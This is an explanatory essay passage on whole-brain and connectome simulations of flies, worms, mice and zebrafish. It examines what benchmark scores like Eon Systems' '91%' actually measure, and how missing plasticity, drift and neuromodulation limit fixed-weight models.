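A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so Shiu and colleagues used its firing as a stand-in for the movement. When they sent the model's sugar neurons random spikes averaging 10 per second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 per second, 455 responded, and MN9 fired. To check that MN9's response depended on the fly's actual wiring, they shuffled the weights among the connections 100 times. With the real weights, MN9 fired in every run at an input of 100 spikes per second, but it fired with only one of the 100 shuffled sets.

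The model also predicted effects that nobody had yet seen in flies. One group of taste neurons, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry, responds to low salt, and earlier work had suggested that their activity attracts flies. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate them in real flies (optogenetics), and the flies extended their proboscises less often to weak sugar. Activating the neurons did not stop the response to strong sugar in either the flies or the model.

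An even better test involved antennal grooming, which depends partly on a neuron called aBN1. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Only the first group strongly activated aBN1, both in the model and in recordings from real flies. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference, but Shiu and colleagues have not yet tested this in flies. The match between model and flies is good evidence that the simulation captures some of the circuit's internal causes, since a simple count of direct synapses would have wrongly suggested that both groups strongly activate aBN1.

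### What the 91% and 95% figures scored

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, announced a virtual fly that used this brain model. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly but did not define the measure. The news site Futurism reported that Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Neither figure measures how closely a virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

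Experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 predictions about neurons and circuits. A typical prediction was that a certain cell type would respond to water, or that silencing it would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues published this score in 2024, when the model had no body.

Most of the 164 predictions came from a single screen of 106 cell types. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in the model to see whether MN9 fired, and in real flies to see whether the rostrum moved.

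| | Rostrum moved in real flies | Rostrum did not move |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably where the press figure came from. But most cell types are unrelated to the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right about 92 of the 106, or 87%. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move the rostrum, with only one false positive. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report that accuracy falls to 84% when they exclude the screen.

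That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. But predicting that a neuron fires when its neighbour does is a much smaller claim than predicting what a fly will do next. None of the scored predictions required the model to respond differently because of something that had happened to it earlier.

### Training the unknown parameters

Every neuron in the Shiu model has the same threshold and time constants, although real neurons differ. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead treated the properties of neurons and synapses as unknown. They modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. To limit the unknowns, they assumed that all neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage,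 and that all synapses from one given type to another have the same strength, which left 734 parameters to find.

The researchers found values for the 734 parameters by training the network on a task. They fed video clips into the simulated light-sensing cells, and a second network, the decoder, had to estimate how things in the picture were moving. The decoder received the neurons' activity at only one instant, so it could not compare successive frames, and the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion. A standard training method adjusted the parameters and the decoder together, in small steps that reduced the error. After training, the parameters stayed constant, as they do in a model fitted to recordings.

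Lappalainen and colleagues used no recordings of neural activity in the training, so they could test the trained models against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Researchers already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two groups of cells in which the fly first detects the direction of motion. When they gave the unknown parameters random values instead, models with the same wiring still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but they predicted direction poorly. Wiring therefore seems to determine some, but not all, of what this circuit does.

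Training did not fully determine how the models worked. In some of the 50 models with the same wiring and task, one type of T4 cell preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The average task errors for these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The first two groups differed by less than half a percent in performance despite using opposite mechanisms, so good performance is a rather weak guide to what happens inside a model.

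### A virtual fly with a borrowed walk

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company connected the Shiu brain model to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. In the company's video, the simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats.

The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The software activates taste neurons in the brain model when the fly touches sugar, and touch neurons in the antennae in response to virtual dust. It then computes the brain's response and reads a handful of output neurons. Most of these are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. Among those the software reads, DNa01 and DNa02 steer the fly, oDN1 sets its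 forward speed, and others start grooming. Another output neuron, MN9, triggers feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

Separate controllers, not the brain model, work out how to move the six legs, and their developers had already trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the controllers. They also ran the Lappalainen model as the fly's visual system, but they call its activity "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. The company lists internal state, plasticity and learning among the things that are largely missing, and Andregg wrote that the fly cannot form long-term memories. He also wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences but that the company takes the possibility of experience seriously.

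A critical essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the controllers produced most of the visible behavior, and that a program with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if touching sugar, otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same video. This criticism of the video seems right, but it doesn't undermine the Shiu model's earlier results, because the three-rule program couldn't predict which neurons suppress feeding. Those results came from experiments on the brain model alone, and the walking fly added little to them. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. Researchers still dispute the criteria for calling anything like it an "upload".

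### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly can walk convincingly with a brain modelled on another animal's. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), the group connected a physics model of the fly's body that rivals NeuroMechFly to a network based on the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a legless worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons.

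The group set the strengths of the worm's connections from synapse counts and never trained them. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body reached the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. The group trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding movements that matched the recorded steps of real flies. After training, the fly's joints moved through realistic angles and its legs moved in coordination.

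The group concluded that realistic behaviour does not require a realistic brain, and called its own model biologically meaningless. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a trained decoder can make a fly's body walk with either a fly's wiring or a worm's, we can infer very little about which wiring the simulation uses from seeing the body walk.

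The sphinx's method differs somewhat from Eon's. Eon's controllers could already produce walking, and the brain model only signalled when to speed up, turn or stop. The sphinx's decoder had to produce every step from the worm's motor activity. In both systems, though, a trained component between brain and legs can produce the behaviour by itself.

The reviewers at the journal *eLife* welcomed the warning but found gaps in the experiment. One wanted the group to shuffle the worm's connectome or replace it with a random network before claiming that a random network would have worked just as well. Two pointed out that worms crawl in rhythmic waves, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm that the decoder turned into steps. The same approach might fail for a task such as visual navigation. One of those two also asked how the group could have discovered that its model was meaningless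 if it hadn't known from the start.

One partial answer is to intervene inside the model. Shiu and colleagues could silence a named neuron in the simulation, silence the same neuron in a fly and compare the results. Nobody can do this with the sphinx, because a worm's neuron has no counterpart in a fly. Another answer is to scramble the model's wiring, the control the reviewer asked for. If the model works just as well afterward, the wiring was not responsible for its success.

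### Brain and nerve cord together

Two newer studies used such controls on connectomes that include the nerve cord as well as the brain. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from BANC, a connectome of one female fly. They kept the Shiu model's parameters and trained nothing. Before giving the network a body, they tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, having written down the criteria for success in advance. To pass, a pathway had to work in the original network and fail in a rewired one, where each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. Seven pathways passed.

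Minnick and colleagues then put the network into NeuroMechFly and let it search for odour sources in nine arenas with walls. The virtual fly reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% after rewiring and about 7% for a random walk at the same speed. When they replayed the fly's own leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2%. This illustrates how a replay differs from a fixed-weight simulation. The same commands had worked before, but they no longer depended on where the fly was.

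Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt this navigation loop in *The cyborg fly*, but found that in the rebuilt version a rule the modellers had written by hand did the navigating. The network contributed a single number, the balance between neurons that favour approaching an odour and neurons that favour avoiding it. Both findings can be true, because if rewiring spoils that number, the fly will get lost even though the rule does the steering. A rewiring test can show that the network's contribution is necessary, but not how much of the task the network carries out.

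Muñoz Arias also ran BANC, which is from a female fly, and a second connectome, from a male, each in its own simulated body, and labelled every part that he had to engineer. Some responses needed no engineered parts. Sugar on the tip of the proboscis made it extend in all five runs with each connectome. When he pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons that resist the push became more active. This reflex persisted under 20 out of 20 changes to the simulated muscles and motors in the male and 19 out of 20 in the female, so it does not seem to depend on one body design.

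But neither network could hold the body upright or walk on six legs. The circuits for single legs produced rhythms of 11 to 14 cycles per second, but only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with smoother equations for firing rates. With all six legs on the ground, the fly tipped over. To make it walk, he had to add an engineered controller, as Eon had.

His shuffling tests also bear on what a scan needs to record. Feeding still worked after he exchanged connections among neurons of the same type. But when he kept all the connections and shuffled the synapse counts among each neuron's outputs, the response of MN9 nearly disappeared. For this behaviour, the fixed weights matter more than exactly which cell of a type each neuron connects to.

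### Failures that plasticity would not repair

Most of these models' failures occur the first time the model receives a stimulus, before a fly would have had any chance to learn, so the missing plasticity is probably not the cause. Some of the failures also have well-supported explanations unrelated to learning.

One cause of the Shiu model's errors is that its neurons have no background activity. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by inhibiting a second inhibitory cell, which normally holds back the feeding circuit. In the model, the second cell is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Adding steady background spiking might solve this, but adding synaptic plasticity would not.

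Another cause is neuromodulation. Silencing a cell type called Usnea disrupts feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues tested whether Usnea releases neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act over longer distances than ordinary transmitters. They reduced the activity of a gene needed to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea, and this disrupted feeding just as silencing the cells did. The connectome includes Usnea's synapses but doesn't show neuropeptide signalling.

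Electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to another, are also missing. When a dark shape grows quickly in a fly's view, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump. Minnick and colleagues found that the giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump, about 0.5% of that neuron's input, and in their model the signal stopped there. In real flies, an electrical synapse also joins the two cells. When they added a connection by hand to represent it, the motor neuron fired.

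Errors in the strength and sign of connections can be just as damaging. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help to store memories of odours. In the BANC model it activated 68% of them, and two different odours activated nearly the same cells. Even weak input switched the network into this state, which continued after the odour had gone. A memory held in activity must also outlast its cause, but this activity carried very little information about which odour had caused it. Minnick and colleagues fixed most of these problems by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength.

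Connecting a simulated network to a body also causes problems. Real flies turn towards the side on which the steering neuron DNa02 is active. In the same model, driving DNa02 on one side raised the activity of the leg motor neurons on that side, but the rule that converted this activity into steps turned the simulated fly the other way.

The worm gives the most direct evidence that a wiring diagram leaves out fast signals as well as slow changes. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in living worms with light and recorded how other neurons responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals did not spread as models based on the anatomy had predicted. Repeating the measurements in mutant worms traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which molecules travel between cells outside the synapses. *The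 neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a first map of such signals and finds a dense network with long chains of relays. A model that contained every synapse among the worm's 302 neurons would therefore still lack many of the connections that affect how signals spread.

Worm modellers have recently tried to make up for this with measurements of neural activity. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the core neurons that control crawling. The modellers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the effects with a measured map of how signals spread in the worm. Without stimulation, the network settled into a steady state in which the neurons for forward movement were more active than those for reversing. This agrees with earlier evidence that the worm's nervous system favours crawling forward.

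BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, combines detailed neurons with a three-dimensional body and surroundings. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) calls it a model of one specific kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system. A third group of models predicts the worm's next neural activity from its recent activity, without copying its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the predictions stay accurate for up to about 20 seconds, but the models receive no sensory input and produce no behaviour.

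Short-term plasticity is harder to rule out as a cause of these failures, because it acts within the one-second runs that Shiu and colleagues used. Hennig's example values assume that each spike releases half the available vesicles and that the refill takes one second. Under his equation, a synapse with these values that fires 100 times a second would fall to about 2% of its rested strength. Fly synapses may behave quite differently, but in the Shiu model they do not weaken at all. The scores may not reflect some of this error, because Shiu and colleagues chose $W_{syn}$ to give a sensible response to steady input at 100 spikes per second, and that value could already include some of the average weakening. A fixed value would not reproduce the difference between the first few spikes and the later ones, but none of the experiments scored that difference.

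### Innate responses and untested ones

These simulations have reproduced parts of several behaviours without changing their weights. Sugar triggers feeding, and bitter tastes suppress it. Touch on the antennae activates the neurons that start grooming, a pushed leg resists, and an approaching object activates the giant fibre. These behaviours are all brief, and a fly can do them without being taught. It makes sense that fixed wiring would do best here, because the animal doesn't need to change to respond.

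Simulations of longer behaviours have needed more additions to the wiring diagram. Walking needed a trained or hand-built controller, and odour search needed at least a hand-written rule for turning the network's output into steps. With these additions, a virtual fly could keep moving for much longer than a reflex lasts. But this does not test whether the fly's past affects what it does, because a fly following the same fixed rules may need no more memory to walk for an hour than for a second.

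Habituation would be a simple test. An experimenter could offer the simulated fly sugar fifty times, with pauses long enough for its activity to settle, and compare its responses with those of a real fly. The Shiu model would not habituate, for the same reason that the slug simulation with fixed weights would not. None of these studies compared a fixed-weight simulation with animals on habituation, on avoiding an odour after punishment, or on remembering a place after the activity had died away. Minnick and colleagues studied learning, but only after adding a rule that let some synapses change.

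The studies also leave open whether a simulation with fixed wiring keeps what the original animal had learned. The fly that supplied a connectome died before the scan, and the researchers compared the resulting models with other flies of the same species. This is a reasonable way to test innate responses, which most flies share, but it can't show whether the FlyWire fly had learned to avoid a particular smell or whether the model would avoid it too. To find out, someone would have to train a fly, test its memory, scan its brain and then give the simulation the same test.

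## Models fitted to recorded brain activity

Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, so researchers who model how a mouse sees usually start from recordings. They show the animal known stimuli while a microscope records its neurons, then train an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity. If $r_i(t)$ is the recorded activity of neuron $i$ at time $t$, and $\hat r_i(t;\theta)$ is the network's prediction with parameters $\theta$, training searches for

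$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_t \sum_i \ell\big(r_i(t),\,\hat r_i(t;\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error, and the sum covers only part of the recording. The researchers then hold $\theta^*$ constant and score the network on the part they withheld.

Neuroscientists often call a model fitted to recorded brain activity a digital twin. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses "sensory digital twin" for a model of a sensory system, and "embodied digital twin" for a model that would also learn from the animal's behaviour and control a body in a virtual environment.

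### Predicting a mouse's visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known sensory twin. The researchers showed videos to mice whose heads were fixed above a treadmill. The mice's neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and a microscope measured the glow six or seven times a second.

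The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to estimate what the mouse could see of the screen. Another estimates the mouse's state from its running speed and pupil size. The largest part, the core, contains loops and turns this information into a set of visual features. A readout then combines the features differently for each neuron.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, with about 66,000 neurons in all. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. To score the models, they correlated predicted and recorded responses to new videos. Because a neuron's responses to the same video vary, they divided each correlation by an estimate of what a perfect model could achieve. If a perfect model could reach 0.6 and the actual model reaches 0.42, the score is 0.7.

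Models that used the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse to reach a median score above 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 is good for this field, but squaring it suggests that the model captures only about 42% of the variation that a perfect model would.

The models also predicted responses to flashing dots, moving dots and other artificial patterns, although they were trained only on natural videos. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons most selective for angle, the preferred angle in the model differed from that in the mouse by a median of 4 degrees. These results are better evidence for the models than accurate predictions on more natural videos would be. But the mice only watched the stimuli, and none of the tests involved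 learning.

Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMouse*, used far more data: 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with over 2.3 million neurons. They trained one network to do several tasks, depending on which parts of the data they hid from it. These are the correlations for their version with 80 million parameters:

| Information given to the model | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
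| The previous second of neural activity | The next second of activity | 0.25 |
| The same, plus the video | The next second of activity | 0.34 |
| 256 other neurons, recorded at the same time | One second of activity | 0.29 |
| The same, plus the video | One second of activity | 0.37 |
| Neural activity | Pupil position | 0.80 |
| Neural activity | Running speed | 0.75 |

We can't compare these correlations directly with the 0.65 above, because Willeke and colleagues did not correct for noise. Some of the gap between 0.37 and 1 is variation that no model could predict. The predictions could still improve, since they kept getting better as more sessions were added. Enlarging the network beyond 80 million parameters barely improved predictions of neural activity, so the researchers conclude that the shortage of data is the main limit.

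### Forecasting a whole fish brain

A larval zebrafish is small and transparent enough for a microscope to record most of its brain at once. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for about two hours. They held the fish in place, projected moving patterns underneath it and detected its attempts to swim from electrical signals in its tail. The session had nine conditions, including flashes, rotating patterns and darkness.

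In the benchmark, a model forecasts the next half minute of activity from either the last few seconds or the last four minutes. For eight of the nine conditions, 70% of the data is used for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. The ninth, in which one side of the fish's view could be darker than the other, is used only for testing.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple forecasts. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other uses the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus. Most models did better than these forecasts overall. But when the models were given only a few seconds of activity and had to predict half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second forecast. That forecast is close to a replay of earlier recordings, so a model can do fairly well on this task without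 capturing much of how the brain works.

Newer models have improved on some of these results. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that an automated search through possible programs found a model that beat all the earlier ones except at forecasting a single step ahead. *Aster* (2026) reports that another automated system matched the best single-step error, 0.0182, with 190 times less computing. That error is about 2% of a neuron's baseline brightness. It is hard to judge how good this is, because the typical error depends on how many neurons are active, and nobody knows how low a perfect model's error would be.

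The errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably contributes to learning and memory. Lueckmann and colleagues did not test whether the models' fixed parameters caused the larger errors.

### Right predictions from the wrong circuit

With a real fish, we can't check whether a model that predicts well has found the right circuit, because nobody knows the whole circuit. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) therefore used a simulated fish in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*. They knew every connection in its 36-unit visual circuit. They recorded the circuit's activity under four patterns of visual motion, used three for training and ordinary testing, and held out the fourth.

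An automated search again wrote and tested hundreds of candidate models. The best one had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods on withheld data from the three familiar patterns. It did much worse on the fourth pattern. The researchers also examined how the model's units affected one another and found that its circuit differed from the simulated fish's. In the fish, one group of neurons responds to motion because an earlier group sends it signals. In the model, the second group's activity was largely independent of those signals and depended instead on connections within the group that do not exist in the fish.

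The researchers then repeated the search, this time specifying which connections existed but not how strong they were. The best model from this search performed far better on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections between the two groups were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and roughly how strong they were. Its error in estimating how units affect one another was more than 30 times smaller.

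In another test, they ran the true circuit without its visual input. Its activity died down, and its forecasts were worse than predicting that each neuron would stay at its recent average. A benchmark that withheld the input would therefore rank the true circuit below that simple prediction.

This was an easy case because the simulated circuit is small, its connections never change, and the researchers could observe all 36 units and their input. A real brain has many more unseen causes, so we can't infer from the simulation how often models fitted to real brain recordings go wrong like this.

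Interventions can help rule out wrong circuits. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may excite B, or a third neuron may excite both, with a longer delay to B. A passive recording of A and B would look the same in both cases. If B keeps firing after we silence A, then A was not the cause. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine large recordings with systematic stimulation of individual neurons. Most large recordings, including those behind the mouse and zebrafish models, contain no such interventions.

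### Learning averaged into one set of parameters

An animal can also learn while researchers are recording it. Suppose that a neuron's response at time $t$ is $w_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the input and $w_t$ is a synaptic weight that changes. If we fit a model with one constant weight by minimising the squared error, the best weight is

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_t w_t u_t^2}{\sum_t u_t^2}$$

The fitted weight is an average of the synapse's weights during the recording, counting moments with stronger input more heavily. If ten equal touches reduce a slug's weight evenly from 1.0 to 0.1, the fitted weight is 0.55. The model's response is then about half the right size at the first touch and more than five times the right size at the last. A test on withheld moments from throughout the same session may not reveal the change, because the weights at those moments have about the same average.

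Including recent activity in the model's input can partly make up for this. In one ZAPBench condition, the experimenters switched every 30 seconds between two settings for how far each swimming stroke appeared to move the fish, and the fish adapted by swimming more or less strongly. A forecasting model given the last four minutes of activity could adjust its predictions to how far the fish had adapted, with no change in its parameters. But the switches came on a regular schedule, so the model could also score well by predicting the average pattern.

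### How much of a brain's life a recording covers

No recording has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, 50% of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans* and 1% of the brain in mice. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and from very small areas.

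Calcium recordings are also slow. They typically take one to 30 measurements a second, too few to separate the spikes of a rapidly firing neuron. ZAPBench used a recording with about one measurement a second, and notes that zebrafish neurons can fire about a hundred times faster. Existing sensors for neuromodulators cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of such signals in these brains.

The short length of recordings matters most for learning. Recordings last from minutes to hours, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that in every species the animal's lifespan is at least 100 to 1,000 times as long. One of the largest worm projects recorded each animal for 16 minutes, but the worm lives for about two weeks, or 1,260 times as long. The ZAPBench session lasted only two hours, partly because microscope light damages cells.

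A model fitted to a few hours of recorded activity has very little information about changes that take days. To study those changes, researchers have to find the same neurons again on later days, and the neurons' responses have often changed.

### Representational drift

Representational drift is a gradual change, over days or weeks, in the set of neurons that respond to the same stimulus or situation. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* summarises a well-known example, in which Laura Driscoll and colleagues recorded from the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Many neurons fired most when the mouse was at a particular place in the maze, but these preferred places shifted over time. Decoders trained on one day's neural activity became less accurate on recordings from more distant days, even though the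 mice ran the maze as well as ever.

Drift also occurs outside the parietal cortex. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed over 110,000 neurons in four other regions while mice ran a figure-8 maze over 47 days. They report that neurons' preferences for places change continuously over days and weeks, while the population's overall pattern of activity mirrors the structure of the maze.

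Behaviour can stay the same while the activity of individual neurons drifts. Suppose a mouse turns left when two neurons together fire ten spikes. On the first day, one fires eight and the other two. A month later, they fire three and seven. A model frozen on the first day still predicts eight and two, so it is wrong by five spikes for each neuron but still predicts the turn correctly. More generally, if behaviour depends only on a weighted sum $a \cdot r$ of the neurons' activity $r$, then a drift $d$ leaves behaviour unchanged whenever $a \cdot d = 0$. Drift in other directions would change behaviour unless the downstream connections changed to compensate.

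A frozen model may therefore stop matching individual neurons within weeks but keep matching the animal's behavior in a familiar maze for much longer. A model that runs by itself does not need to follow the drift, because the parts that produce its activity and the parts that read it are both frozen. A frozen part connected to a living brain might do worse, because the neurons around it would keep changing.

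Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, fitted a model to fMRI scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes and checked how well it predicted scans from other sessions. The fit changed steadily over many months. But the differences between the brain's responses to different pictures stayed the same, so other brain areas may still have been able to tell the pictures apart in the same way. fMRI measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, so the study can't show how individual neurons changed.

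### Learning, noise or changed behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much drift comes from learning. Synapses also change without any activity to cause it. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* explains that if this were the only cause of drift, neurons' responses should wander randomly, whereas if experience causes drift, they should tend to change in a direction that reflects what the animal experienced. There is some evidence that experience affects drift, but the effect varies. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, daily exposure to an odour halves the rate of drift in the response to it. In the hippocampus, experience seems to make neurons' preferences for places less stable.

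Some apparent drift may come from the animal's behaviour. A mouse that is more alert, runs more or looks at a different part of the picture may have different neural activity even if its synapses have not changed. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found similar drift in many brain areas while mice viewed natural images, including a part of the hippocampus where the neurons did not respond reliably to the images. Drift there is hard to explain as a change in how the brain represents the images.

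Researchers also don't agree on whether drift does anything useful. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists proposals that drift is a flaw the brain has to compensate for, that it makes continual learning possible, and that it marks when each memory formed.

For a simulation with fixed weights, the cause of drift matters more than the amount. If drift is random, a frozen copy loses little by not drifting, because the original brain could easily have drifted differently. If drift comes from changes in alertness or running, a frozen model could follow it if it receives those variables as inputs, as the model by Wang and colleagues does. But if drift stores what the animal experiences, a frozen copy is missing part of the animal's learning, even while the two still behave alike in a familiar maze. The causes probably overlap, and we can't tell from these studies how much each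 one contributes.

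## Experiments that switch plasticity off or on

Biologists can't hold every synapse in a living animal at its current strength, but they can remove some of the cells or molecules that synapses need in order to change, and then see what the animal still does. These experiments are the closest we have to a living animal with fixed synapses, but they are only a rough approximation, because each leaves some plasticity in place and most also damage something else.

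### Flies that fail to learn about odours

In the usual test of learning in flies, an experimenter gives a group of flies one odour with electric shocks and a second odour without, then lets them choose between the two in a T-shaped maze. The score is the fraction of flies that avoid the odour paired with shocks minus the fraction that choose it. If 80 flies out of 100 avoid it, the score is 0.6. Flies that have learned nothing should score about zero, provided the experimenter swaps the odours in another group to cancel out any preference for one of them.

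Geneticists have used tests like this to find mutant flies that learn badly. Two of the best known, *dunce* and *rutabaga*, have defects in enzymes that control cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells. *Dunce* flies break it down too slowly, and *rutabaga* flies make too little of it. Cyclic AMP also helps serotonin strengthen synapses in the sea slug, so it makes sense that both mutations impair learning. But the mutants differ from a frozen copy of a normal adult fly in two ways. Their defective enzymes are also used by neurons that have little to do with odour memory, and they have had the defect since they were eggs, so their brains may have developed differently.

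In *Associative odor learning in Drosophila abolished by chemical ablation of mushroom bodies*, de Belle and Heisenberg (1994) instead removed a whole brain structure, the paired mushroom bodies, each of which is built around some 2,500 Kenyon cells. They fed newly hatched larvae a drug that kills the cells from which the mushroom bodies grow. The adult flies behaved normally in most respects but could not learn to associate an odour with a shock.

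A fly that can't smell the odour or feel the shock would also fail this test, so controls must check both senses. Flies without mushroom bodies avoid strong odours as normal flies do, according to *Temporally specific engagement of distinct neuronal circuits regulating olfactory habituation in Drosophila*. For shocks, the best comparison comes from flies whose mushroom bodies were damaged by heat during development. In *Thermal Disruption of Mushroom Body Development and Odor Learning in Drosophila*, these flies averaged 53% of the normal score across several delays after training, although they avoided the 80-volt shocks used in training as strongly as other flies did. The same paper notes that several learning mutants have similar defects.

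Fruit flies with defective or missing mushroom bodies can still learn some things. In *Drosophila mushroom body mutants are deficient in olfactory learning* (1985), Heisenberg, Borst and colleagues studied mutants that lack most of the connections between the input and output of the mushroom bodies. These flies learned nothing about odours from shocks, but they still learned something from sugar rewards. Male flies normally court less after being rejected by females that have already mated. In *Mushroom Body Ablation Impairs Short-Term Memory And Long-Term Memory Of Courtship Conditioning* (1999), males without mushroom bodies also learned to court less, but within 30 minutes they were courting as much as untrained males, while normal males were still courting less an hour after training. Synapses elsewhere in the brain may have stored the shorter memory, so a copy of the brain with all its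 synapses frozen could do worse than these males.

The ablated flies don't show that a frozen copy would behave normally apart from its failures of learning, because removing the mushroom bodies differs from freezing them in two ways. First, a frozen copy would keep the odour memories that its mushroom bodies contained, while the ablated flies had nowhere to form such memories. Second, the mushroom bodies also affect how the fly responds from moment to moment. In the habituation study, ablated flies avoided an odour less after just one minute of exposure, when normal flies had not yet changed. If habituation depends on synapses changing, a frozen copy would do the opposite and keep avoiding the odour for too long.

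### One minute of training

Each odour activates a small group of Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons that push the fly to approach or avoid the odour. A shock activates neurons that release dopamine. *Pairing-Dependent Plasticity in a Dissected Fly Brain Is Input-Specific and Requires Synaptic CaMKII Enrichment and Nighttime Sleep* describes how the synapses from Kenyon cells onto the output neurons weaken when dopamine reaches part of the mushroom body while those cells are active there. This makes the fly more likely to avoid the odour.

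Suppose an odour makes an approach neuron and an avoidance neuron fire ten spikes each, and the fly has no preference. If training with shocks weakens the approach neuron's input so that it fires only seven, the fly turns away. In a frozen copy, both neurons would still fire ten spikes, however many shocks the copy received.

One minute of training can cause this change, which lasts at least half an hour. In *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*, flies smelled an odour for one minute while receiving 12 shocks. Between 30 and 60 minutes later, the trained odour excited an output neuron called MVP2 less than it did in flies that had smelled the same odours without shocks. The recordings started too late to show whether the synapses weakened at the first shock or only after the last.

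Fly larvae show a similar effect. In *Circuits for integrating learned and innate valences in the insect brain*, researchers paired an attractive odour with activation of neurons that signal punishment. After this training, an output neuron that promotes approach responded less to the odour on average, though the change varied a lot between larvae. In earlier behavioural tests with the same kind of punishment, about 30% fewer larvae approached the odour after training.

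The weakening is also uneven across synapses. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons of the Drosophila Mushroom Body* measured calcium at the sites where Kenyon cells release transmitter. Pairing an odour with dopamine reduced the calcium signal at some of these sites and increased it at others, even along a single axon, depending on how large the signal had been before. A modeller adding plasticity to a frozen mushroom body may therefore need a more complicated rule than "weaken every active synapse when dopamine arrives".

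### Blocking one receptor in rats and mice

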